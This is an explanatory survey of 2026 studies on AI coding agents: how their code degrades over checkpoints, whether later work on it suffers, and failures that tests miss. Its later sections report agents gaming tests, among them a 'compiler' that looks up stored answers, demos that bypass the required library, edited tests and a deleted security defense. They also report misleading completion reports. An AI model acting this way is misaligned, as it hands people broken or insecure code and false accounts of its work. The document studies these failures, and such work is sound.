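When agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the code usually becomes more repetitive, and more of its complexity ends up in a few large functions. It is less clear that this makes later work harder. Agents succeed less often when they build on agents' code than when they build on people's, but the usual quality metrics mostly don't predict when this will happen.

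### Programs that grow step by step

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task in a codebase that people wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own design decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) gives agents 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets new requirements and its own code from the previous one, but not the earlier conversation.

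In one problem, the agent builds a command-line program that searches code. At the first checkpoint, the program only has to find text in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches based on code structure, the fourth automatic fixes, and the fifth three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

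The requirements describe only a program's outside behavior, such as its commands and the format of its output. The agent decides how to divide the program into files and functions. It sees some examples but no test suite, because the tests used to evaluate each checkpoint are held out.

A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. By this strict standard, the best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem. But GPT 5.5's program passed every test of the main features at 66.8% of checkpoints, so many of its failures were on tests of error handling, unusual input or older requirements.

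### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also score the code itself at every checkpoint. Their first score, structural erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is the number of branches in a function plus one. An `if` or a loop, for example, adds a branch. Each function f has a mass that depends on its complexity and on its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

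structural erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

The square root makes length count for less than complexity. Here is the calculation for a program with three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| **B** | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| **C** | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

Only C is above the threshold, so structural erosion is 120 / 145, or 0.83.

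Suppose a programmer splits C into two functions of 50 lines each. A complexity of 12 means that C had 11 branches, so the new functions could have six and five branches, and therefore complexities of 7 and 6. Neither exceeds 10, so the score falls from 0.83 to 0 even though every branch is still there. If each function does a clear job of its own, the program has probably improved, but an arbitrary split through the middle would get the same score.

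The threshold also makes the score jump. If C had a complexity of 10, structural erosion would be 0. One more `if` in C would raise the score to 110 / 135, or 0.81.

The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that belong to a clone or match a pattern of wasteful code:

verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ cloned lines| / all lines

These 137 patterns cover habits such as storing a value in a variable that the code uses only once. A line that is both cloned and flagged counts once. For example, if a 1,000-line program has 200 cloned lines and 150 flagged lines, and 50 lines are both, its verbosity is 300 / 1,000, or 0.30.

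Neither score measures architectural erosion, because neither compares the code with its intended design. For example, the web shop's discount page reads the database directly, but both of its functions are simple, so its structural erosion is 0. Structural erosion estimates can also point in the opposite direction from other structural results, as they did in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), which compares agents' changes to two architectures.

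### Both scores usually rise

Structural erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 at the start of a problem to 23.7 at the end. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%, so clones account for nearly all the growth in verbosity.

For example, in Claude Opus 4.7's solution to one problem, the `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the last checkpoint, the agent had replaced that tool with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, although a single helper function could have handled them all.

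Training may encourage wordy code. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites research in which models earned higher rewards largely by writing longer responses. It also cites research on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. Neither line of research studied code quality directly.

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts with three GPT models. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and trivial wrapper functions, and the other told the agent to plan before writing code. Both prompts lowered the scores from the start. With the list of bad habits, GPT 5.5's average structural erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the scores still rose by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over time with the list of bad habits.

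GPT 5.5 solved 9.2% of checkpoints when prompted with the list of bad habits, down from 14.8%. The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

### Newer models and repeated feedback

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, ran four newer models on 35 of the 36 problems. In one condition, the agent worked without interruption. In another, it got a general reminder about readable and testable code after each turn in which it changed code. In a third, the reminder came with a report listing every changed function with complexity above 6. The table shows structural erosion at the last checkpoint.

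| Model | No message | Reminder | Reminder and complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 0.63 | 0.43 | Below 0.01 |
| **GLM-5.3 Flash** | 0.71 | 0.53 | Below 0.01 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 0.43 | 0.05 | Below 0.01 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 0.83 | 0.70 | Below 0.01 |

The first and last columns are approximate because they are calculated from published differences between the conditions. They also aren't directly comparable with the scores of the 15 earlier models, which ranged from 0.49 to 0.76. Those scores are averages over all checkpoints, and the agents ran in different software. Still, newer models clearly don't avoid the problem by default. Claude Haiku 5.5 avoided nearly all of it with only the general reminder. The study did not include the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which may score differently.

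Repeated feedback from the complexity report kept structural erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, whereas prompts had not prevented its growth. Most of the reduction came from splitting functions, the weakness shown in the example with function C. Chapados and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. Only 9% to 14% of the reduction remained for every model except Claude Haiku 5.5, which had little structural erosion left to remove.

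Some of the improvement was real, since the total number of branches fell by about 15% for the same three models. Chapados and colleagues also examined the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs and judged that 17 divided the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of good structure when the agent has received such feedback, because the agent had a target to meet.

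### Small new programs against maintained libraries

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 Python repositories on GitHub.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbosity** | 0.44 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| **Structural erosion** | 0.68 | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| **Growth in verbosity per step** | 0.0144 | 0.0022 | 6.5 |
| **Growth in structural erosion per step** | 0.0264 | 0.0053 | 5.0 |

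Agents wrote their programs from scratch in a few sessions, while the human repositories include major frameworks that many people have reviewed and cleaned up over the years. The agents' standard prompt was to implement a program that meets the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do," so they also had little reason to write tidy code.

Program size could also affect the score, because one complex function counts for more in a small program. Function C gives the three-function program a score of 0.83, but in a library with 100 functions like B, the score would be 0.07. Larger programs also tend to have more complex functions, though, and the human data show little sign of a size effect. Structural erosion averaged 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 stars and 0.37 in those with at least 10,000. Stars only roughly indicate a project's size and upkeep, but if either explained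 the gap between human and agent code, the projects with few stars should have scored closer to the agents' programs.

A more serious problem is that Orlanski and colleagues did not match the agents' programs and the human repositories by purpose. Many of the benchmark's tasks are to build parsers, rule engines or command-line tools, which need many branches because they handle many different cases. The human repositories also include web frameworks and scientific libraries.

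The verbosity patterns may also favor people, because the patterns target wasteful code that agents tend to write. A list based on human programmers' bad habits could produce a smaller gap. Some human repetition is also deliberate. Hugging Face's `transformers` library keeps a separate file for each family of models, which gives it a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average.

The growth rates are even harder to compare because the steps differ. A step for an agent is a checkpoint that adds a group of features, while a step for a human repository is the interval between two randomly sampled commits, which may contain one small fix or months of work. Growth per added line would be a fairer measure. The shares of projects that got worse differ less than the growth rates do. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human repositories with enough data and 75.5% of the agents' runs, while structural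 erosion rose in 53% of those repositories and 77% of the runs.

Hidden AI use in the human repositories is probably a minor issue. In the 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, structural erosion typically rose by 0.014, far too little to affect the comparison.

The ratios of 2.0 and 2.3 therefore don't measure how much worse agents' code is than people's, which would require people to work through the same checkpoints. The rise within each run is better evidence of decay because it is measured against an earlier version of the same program. But without human runs, nobody knows how much of that rise would occur in any growing program.

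### Whether the scores predict later trouble

A rising score matters mainly if it makes the next change harder. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how strongly several measures at one checkpoint correlated with the pass rate and cost at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
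|---|---|---|
| **Structural erosion** | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| **Share of cloned lines** | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| **Highest complexity of any function** | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| **Lines of code** | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Structural erosion had almost no relation to whether the next checkpoint went well. Changing the thresholds or the way length was counted helped little, and the strongest version reached −0.136. Line count predicted both outcomes better than structural erosion or clones did.

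These correlations mix different problems and models, which could hide an effect, so the feedback experiment is more informative. With the complexity report, nearly all structural erosion disappeared at every checkpoint, yet the final programs' pass rate on held-out tests changed by 0.3 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to +1.8). If structural erosion seriously hindered agents, programs with little of it should have passed more tests by the end.

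However, the programs were small, and Chapados and colleagues suggest that simpler structure may help only in much larger codebases. The experiment also mostly changed how the agents divided their functions, so deeper design faults may still cause trouble.

### The same task on two histories

An agent can fail a later task because the task is hard or because the code it starts from is bad. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by giving agents the same task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python repositories. They ran five agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models each, producing 1,996 pairs of runs on second and third tasks.

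Agents' completion rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The rate was lower in all ten combinations of program and model. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so random variation is unlikely to explain the lower rate.

The gap grew to 14.0 points when the code had to pass the tests from earlier tasks as well as the new ones, which is the definition of success used in this table.

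| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success on developers' history | Success on agent's history | Difference for the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| **Already fails earlier tests** | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| **Passes all earlier tests** | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's starting code already failed an earlier test, and the agent almost never fixed the fault. Part of the 14.0 points comes from the scoring, which counts an inherited failure against the agent again even though it wasn't asked to fix the fault and couldn't see the tests. In a project that keeps its tests in the repository, the agent could run them and would be more likely to notice the failure.

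Faults in an agent's earlier code also interfered with its later work. One library reads diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. An agent's first task was to write a function that accepts a diff as a string. Its function dropped the line endings and failed the tests. The next task was to accept strings in another part of the library, and the agent reused its faulty approach and failed again. When it started from the developers' function instead, it completed the second task.

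Some inherited failures may not be real faults, because a test written for the developers' version may expect a name that the instructions never mentioned. About a quarter of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures. But performance on the new task was still 4.4 points lower when the inherited failures consisted only of wrong results.

Agents had no clear disadvantage when building on their own code if it passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues compared 619 such pairs after removing tasks that they could not check or that the earlier changes had already solved. Success was 2.7 points higher on the agent's own history, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. They conclude that agents leave behind failing tests more than code that is hard to maintain.

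That conclusion is sound for short sequences but too strong for agents' code in general. The agent had made at most two changes before the task in question, and the developers' versions of these changes had a median length of 17 lines. A codebase is unlikely to decay much after so few small changes. The interval for the new task alone runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a modest disadvantage remains possible.

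Pan and colleagues then looked for features of the agent's earlier changes that might explain the individual results, such as their size, complexity and number of dependents. None predicted the cases where the agent succeeded only on the developers' history. Earlier changes tended to be simpler in the cases where it succeeded only on its own history. This could mean that complexity matters, but there were only 53 such cases. They also tested 24 associations, so about one would look significant by chance. The clearest pattern was that agents did better when their earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed.

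### When the old tests still pass

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou et al., 2026) found a disadvantage to building on agents' code even when that code passed the existing tests. Its method, CodeThread, takes a task from an existing benchmark and removes the bodies of the functions that the task will need to change. An agent rewrites them, and its version must pass the tests that the original passed. The agent then attempts the benchmark task twice, once with its own version and once with the human version.

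Across four models and four benchmarks, agents succeeded less often on the agent's version than on the human version in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Some individual figures mean little because one benchmark had only 16 tasks, so a single task changes its result by about six points. The overall pattern is more convincing. In the 454 cases where the agent succeeded on only one version, it was the human version 64% of the time.

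Patel and colleagues tested whether 12 features could predict which version would succeed. Eight of these were differences between the two versions in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, number of executable statements, and Halstead volume (a size measure based on operators and operands), each measured before and after the benchmark task. None of the differences before the task predicted the outcome, and only the difference in the number of statements did afterwards. The agent's own version was more likely to be the one that failed when the agent added more code to it.

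A change in how the code checked input or handled errors was a better predictor of failure. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the human version reported an error. If the agent's version contained such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). Unlike a long function, such a change alters the code's behavior, in ways the existing tests did not cover. A language model traced about a fifth of the failures on agents' code to such a change, and the rest remain unexplained.

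The metrics may still be useful. Each agent ran only once per version, and chance alone would make the two versions win about equally often, so as many as 324 of the 454 cases could be noise. That much noise would make any real link between a metric and later success hard to detect.

The results of CodeThread and SWE-Maintain may differ because later tasks in CodeThread were more likely to involve the agent's code. In CodeThread, the next task always required changes to functions that the agent had just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of the later tasks changed a file that an earlier developer patch had also changed, so the later tasks would often not have touched a defect in the agent's code. CodeThread also excluded rewrites that already solved the next task, which may have removed some of the agents' best work, and it tested older models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

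### Messy code costs more to change

Poor structure might make agents work harder without making them fail. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made six pairs of repositories with the same behavior and architecture but different numbers of SonarQube warnings. Agents made three of the pairs by degrading clean code, with changes such as adding duplicates and dead code, and the other three by cleaning up messy code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in both versions of the repository.

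On average, the agent passed 91.3% of the tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Because it passed most of the tests on both, harder tasks might have revealed a difference in success.

The savings depended on the task. The agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on the cleaner code when the work spanned several modules, but 1.8% more when the work was inside one complex method or class. Cleaning up such a method often meant splitting it into helpers, which gave the agent more places to look. In one Java library, replacing two huge functions with short ones that call named helpers cut token use on one task by 35%, because the agent could search for the right helper by name. In another project, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and token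 use rose by 8%. Splitting therefore seems to help when it makes code easier to find, but structural erosion doesn't measure how easy code is to find.

Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, the company that makes SonarQube, so they have a commercial interest in showing that its warnings matter. Their evidence that cleaner code reduces token use is also modest. The agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner side of the pair in 16 of 27 tasks, not counting six control tasks designed to show no effect, and that split could easily occur by chance. Because both sides of each pair had the same architecture, the study can't show how a broken boundary between modules would affect an agent.

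### Ninety days after the merge

Agents' code did not clearly need more maintenance than people's in its first 90 days in real projects. Kraishan collected 37,623 pull requests by agents and people and followed the 26,283 merged ones with complete data. For each, Kraishan counted later commits to the file that the pull request had changed most and searched those commits' messages for signs of a revert, which undoes an earlier change.

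| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert | Odds compared with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 11.5% | – |
| **Codex** | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| **Claude Code** | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
| **Cursor** | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| **Copilot** | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| **Devin** | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and in opposite directions, so an average over all agents would hide Devin's higher rate.

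The revert rates are rough. The search appears to count any revert of the file within 90 days, even if it undid someone else's change, so busy files would get higher rates regardless of who wrote the pull request. It also misses cases where a developer rewrote the code without reverting it. The human and agent pull requests also don't all come from the same repositories. Agents opened only 9,750 pull requests in the repositories that supplied the human ones, but the table includes 17,756 from Codex alone, so many of those must come from other projects, where reverts may be rarer for unrelated reasons.

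Kraishan also measured churn, the number of follow-up commits per 100 changed lines. Claude Code had the lowest median churn, 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people, but its pull requests were much larger. At the median sizes, one follow-up commit gives a churn of 1.9 for a human pull request (52 lines) and 0.2 for one by Claude Code (495 lines), so size alone could account for nearly the whole gap. The number of follow-up commits differed negligibly between Claude Code and people, and only Copilot's pull requests had noticeably fewer.

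These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and 90 days is a short time to observe problems that build up over many changes. A low number of follow-up commits may mean that the code works well, that nobody has needed to change it yet, or that developers avoid it because it is hard to change.

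## Specification violations that tests do not catch

Coding agents can pass every test available to them and still not deliver what the task requires. In the clearest experiment, agents had to build a reusable library. In seven of the 12 runs where they had access to the tests, part of the library was missing or the agent's own demo bypassed it. Nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary work.

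### Four kinds of hidden violation

A hidden specification violation occurs when code fails to meet a stated or plainly intended requirement and the visible tests do not reveal the failure. A requirement can be plainly intended even if nobody writes it down. For example, an agent should know without being told that customers must not see each other's orders.

Suppose the web shop's team asks an agent for a discount calculator that both the website and the newsletter program can use. The tests check the prices of three products on the website, and every test passes. The agent's work could still fail in any of these ways.

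| Kind | Requirement | What the agent delivered |
|---|---|---|
| **Untested behavior** | Customers can combine two discounts | The price is wrong when two discounts apply |
| **Missing structure** | The website and the newsletter share one calculator | The calculation is inside the discount page, where the newsletter can't use it |
| **Broken design constraint** | `ui` must not import `storage` | The page reads the database directly |
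| **Poor speed or security** | The page loads quickly with 10,000 products | The page sends a separate database query for each product |

A missing structure is something the team asked the agent to build, whereas a design constraint limits how the agent may build anything. Checking more prices could reveal the first fault but not the other three, because the page still shows the right prices in those cases. They need other checks, such as a test that calls the calculator from the newsletter program, a dependency rule or a speed measurement.

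### Mistakes, shortcuts and misleading reports

The same faulty code can have different causes. An agent makes an honest mistake if it tries to meet a requirement and fails, or never notices the requirement. It takes a shortcut if it does enough to pass the tests but skips work it recognized as part of the task.

A misleading report is a fault in the agent's message, not in its code. The agent says it delivered something it did not. A false report can follow a mistake or a shortcut, and an agent that misunderstands its own code can give one without intending to deceive.

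Researchers can seldom tell from the code alone which of these happened. If the discount calculator ignores combined discounts, the agent may have overlooked them or noticed that no test covers them, and the code would be the same either way. An exception would be a calculator that only lists the three products from the tests with their correct prices, since an honest attempt would hardly look like that. In most cases, researchers need a record of the agent's work or an experiment that changes one condition, such as whether the agent can run the tests.

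### Features that work alone but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's program. Its 30 systems-programming tasks range from a JSON parser (1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification, starter code and visible tests that it can run any number of times.

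Each visible test covers a single feature, while the held-out tests combine features. In the task to build an SQL database, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A held-out test may do all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and every task has a reference solution that passes both sets of tests.

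The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving the goal the score stands for.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gap grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), and the 27-point increase describes the worst runs, not typical ones.

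Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but every model had one. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of about 43 to 48 points, depending on the method for choosing which version of a program to develop further. Current agents use newer models, so their gaps may be smaller.

Codex took a clear shortcut when it had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into a form that a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The finished "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

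A separate search program was partly responsible for that outcome. It ran the agent repeatedly and selected versions by their visible test scores. An earlier version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A team that automatically keeps whichever version passes the most tests could make the same choice.

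Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but shared no structure. In one SQL database, each command had its own code, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, although they count it in the reward hacking gap.

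### Why the gap may reflect a lack of skill

An agent can score lower on held-out tests than on visible tests without taking any shortcut, because the held-out tests are harder. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of cases, independently of the others. Tests of single features then pass 95% of the time, but tests that combine five features pass about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), which is a gap of 18 points. Agents also fix the faults that visible tests reveal, which raises the visible score further.

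Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that required combinations, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks. They conclude that some combinations are hard to get right even when visible tests require them. The improvement for the database is uncertain because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points.

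The larger gaps of weaker models also fit this explanation, since less skilled programmers would have more trouble with combinations.

Some gaps come from tests that omit a whole category of requirements. Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's compiler tests on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Claude had developed the compiler using a different collection of more than 900 test programs, none of which tested whether it rejected invalid programs. The agent had not worked with SpecBench's visible tests, so it can't have taken a shortcut to pass them.

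The compiler's 14.5-point gap is probably an underestimate, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the collection that guided its development. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

SpecBench is therefore good evidence that visible tests overstate how well large programs meet their specifications, but much weaker evidence of how often agents take shortcuts.

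### A library that its own demo did not use

Breaking a decoupled design can itself violate the specification. The closest case is in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), where agents had to rebuild a table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's interface component library, for a different web framework. The instructions called for a reusable library of separate building blocks and explicitly ruled out "monolithic demos".

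The 222 tests worked by clicking and typing in a browser, so they needed a demo application that displayed the library's components. This made a shortcut possible, because a demo can pass the tests with its own sorting code instead of the library's.

```
Requested:   tests → demo → library (sorting, selection, resizing)

Delivered:   tests → demo (its own sorting, selection, resizing)
                     library (unused or missing)
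```

GitHub's Copilot command-line agent did the task with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model had three runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 18:

- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests, and its instructions called them a development aid and not the goal.
- The agent could run the tests, and its instructions left out that warning and some other guidance.

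An agent with access to the tests could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The existing Fluent UI table passed all 222 tests, so none of them required incorrect behavior.

Ma and colleagues then examined row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation in each result. They recorded a fault if the library lacked one of these features or if the demo reimplemented one that the library already had.

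| Condition | Model | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs with at least one unused or missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tests** | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| **No tests** | GPT-5.5 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| **Tests with the warning** | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| **Tests with the warning** | GPT-5.5 | 161 to 222 | 2 of 3 |
| **Tests without the warning** | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 2 of 3 |
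| **Tests without the warning** | GPT-5.5 | 221 to 222 | 3 of 3 |

Each of the seven faulty runs passed at least 221 tests. The worst one produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

To confirm that library code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced it with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. The test results stayed the same in all 12 cases of unused code, but some tests failed in three comparison cases where the demo did call the library. For example, two runs had each passed all 29 resizing tests before the replacement. Afterward, one still passed all 29 and the other passed 17.

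The comparison with the runs without tests is weaker than the table suggests. Ma and colleagues wrote the demos for those six runs and made them call the library, so no demo could bypass it. The audit also recorded no fault in one of those libraries, although it had no code for arrow-key navigation. The result doesn't depend on this comparison, because the agents broke an explicit instruction in seven runs and the tests did not detect this.

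Unused library code is also a milder fault than missing code, because the team would still receive a sorting service, even though no browser test had exercised it. Ma and colleagues tested the libraries from the runs without tests by connecting them to new demos, but they report no such scores for the unused code, so how well it works is unknown.

Agents that could not see the tests wrote real libraries but left 33 to 74 of the tested behaviors missing or wrong. They relied on their own small tests, which did not run the table in a browser. Agents with access to the tests got nearly all of that behavior right but neglected work that the tests did not cover. All three Claude runs without the tests prepared the library for publication and included at least ten files of the agent's own tests, while none of the six Claude runs with the tests did either.

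The study covers one task and 18 runs, so its seven in 12 does not estimate how often agents do this, a question Ma and colleagues leave open. One way to expose an unused library is to have someone else build on it. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), which cites their finding, introduces a benchmark for how well an agent designs a library for other agents.

### What the agents said they had delivered

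Two agents gave misleading reports about what the team had asked for. The agent that produced the single 1,758-line file reported that it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and that 222 tests had passed. The features existed, but not as separate, reusable parts. Another agent reported that it had finished a component library, but the library had no code to manage selection, sorting or resizing.

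Ma and colleagues also criticize a third report, which listed services for selection, sorting and column sizing. This case is less clear, because the library did contain those services. But the test result beside the list was misleading, because a reader would assume that the tests had covered the services.

The agents' working notes give some evidence of shortcuts. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four parts. But a Claude agent looked for the "minimum implementation needed" to pass the tests and still built a library that its demo used throughout, so such notes don't reliably predict what an agent will deliver. The notes are also only summaries, because model providers encrypt the full reasoning.

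Ma and colleagues discuss whether the agents lacked integrity or competence but do not settle the question. The notes suggest that some agents deliberately aimed to pass the tests, but the final reports could mean that the agents did not see that what they had built differed from what the task required.

### Tasks that contradict themselves

Sometimes a violation is unavoidable because the description and the tests conflict. If the web shop's task requires every price to have two decimals but a test expects "€5", no code can satisfy both. The best response is to report the conflict, but agents often don't. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests were deliberately changed to contradict the task. Agents commonly edited the tests or wrote the expected answers into the code.

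Specification violations that tests miss can be dangerous. In one of Biyani and Dvijotham's examples, an agent was told to keep a defense against session fixation, an attack in which someone plants a known session identifier and uses it after the victim logs in. The defense gives the user a new identifier. A corrupted test conflicted with this, so the agent deleted the line that changes the identifier. It then reported that all tests passed, which was true but hid the violation.

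SpecGuard tries to find such conflicts before an agent starts work. It uses a language model in three steps:

1. The model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a small program in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The program states what the correct output should be.
2. The model separately translates the tests into Lean.
3. The model connects the two, and Lean checks whether the program from the first step fails any of the translated tests.

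In one task, for example, a Django function must write years with four digits. The program from the first step writes year 1 as `0001`, but a corrupted test requires `001`. Lean can prove that the two outputs differ, so any code that follows the description must fail the test.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks with corrupted tests. "Cleared" means that SpecGuard missed the conflict, and the last column gives false alarms on the original tasks.

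| Model | Detected | Of all tasks, proved in Lean | Cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| **Kimi K3** | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |

When simply asked whether each task contained a conflict, GPT-5.6 Sol detected 60.2% of the conflicts, slightly more than SpecGuard, with fewer false alarms. However, it judged the other 39.8% to be free of conflicts, whereas SpecGuard marked most of the conflicts it missed as inconclusive. If a team using SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol also held back the inconclusive tasks, it would stop about 92% of the contradictory tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

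A proof is reliable only if the translation behind it is accurate. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. In one case, the connecting code reported a failure without reading the test's requirements. SpecGuard also did less well on 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects, where it detected nine, cleared one and was inconclusive on 12.

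SpecGuard covers only requirements about inputs and outputs, so it can't find contradictions between structural rules. For example, one rule may require code in `ui` to reuse `format_price`, while another forbids `ui` from importing the folder that contains it. A violation in the finished code may therefore be due to contradictory rules in the task as much as to the agent.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

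FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company behind the coding agent Devin, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write tasks and grading criteria for their own code. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a change may touch or have a language model judge the code's quality. A change scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion whose failure would make a maintainer refuse to merge the change. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the weighted criteria it meets.

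One task asks for a helper function that prints warnings and requires the rest of the program to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for only the first line of a longer warning. This simplified version shows the difference.

```cpp
// What the maintainer required
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// What the agent wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
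std::cerr     << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output can't distinguish them. If the team later changes the helper to send warnings to a log file, the agent's second line will still go to the screen. The web shop has the same problem when a page bypasses `format_price`. In FrontierCode, this fault is a blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. When the benchmark was released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The share without a blocking fault is at least as high as the score.

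The scores also combine hidden violations with faults that ordinary tests would catch, so they don't measure how common hidden violations are. Lu and colleagues said they did not plan to publish the first version's tasks because they wanted to keep them out of training data. Without the tasks, it is hard for outsiders to check the criteria.

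## Using clone and conformance metrics to flag violations

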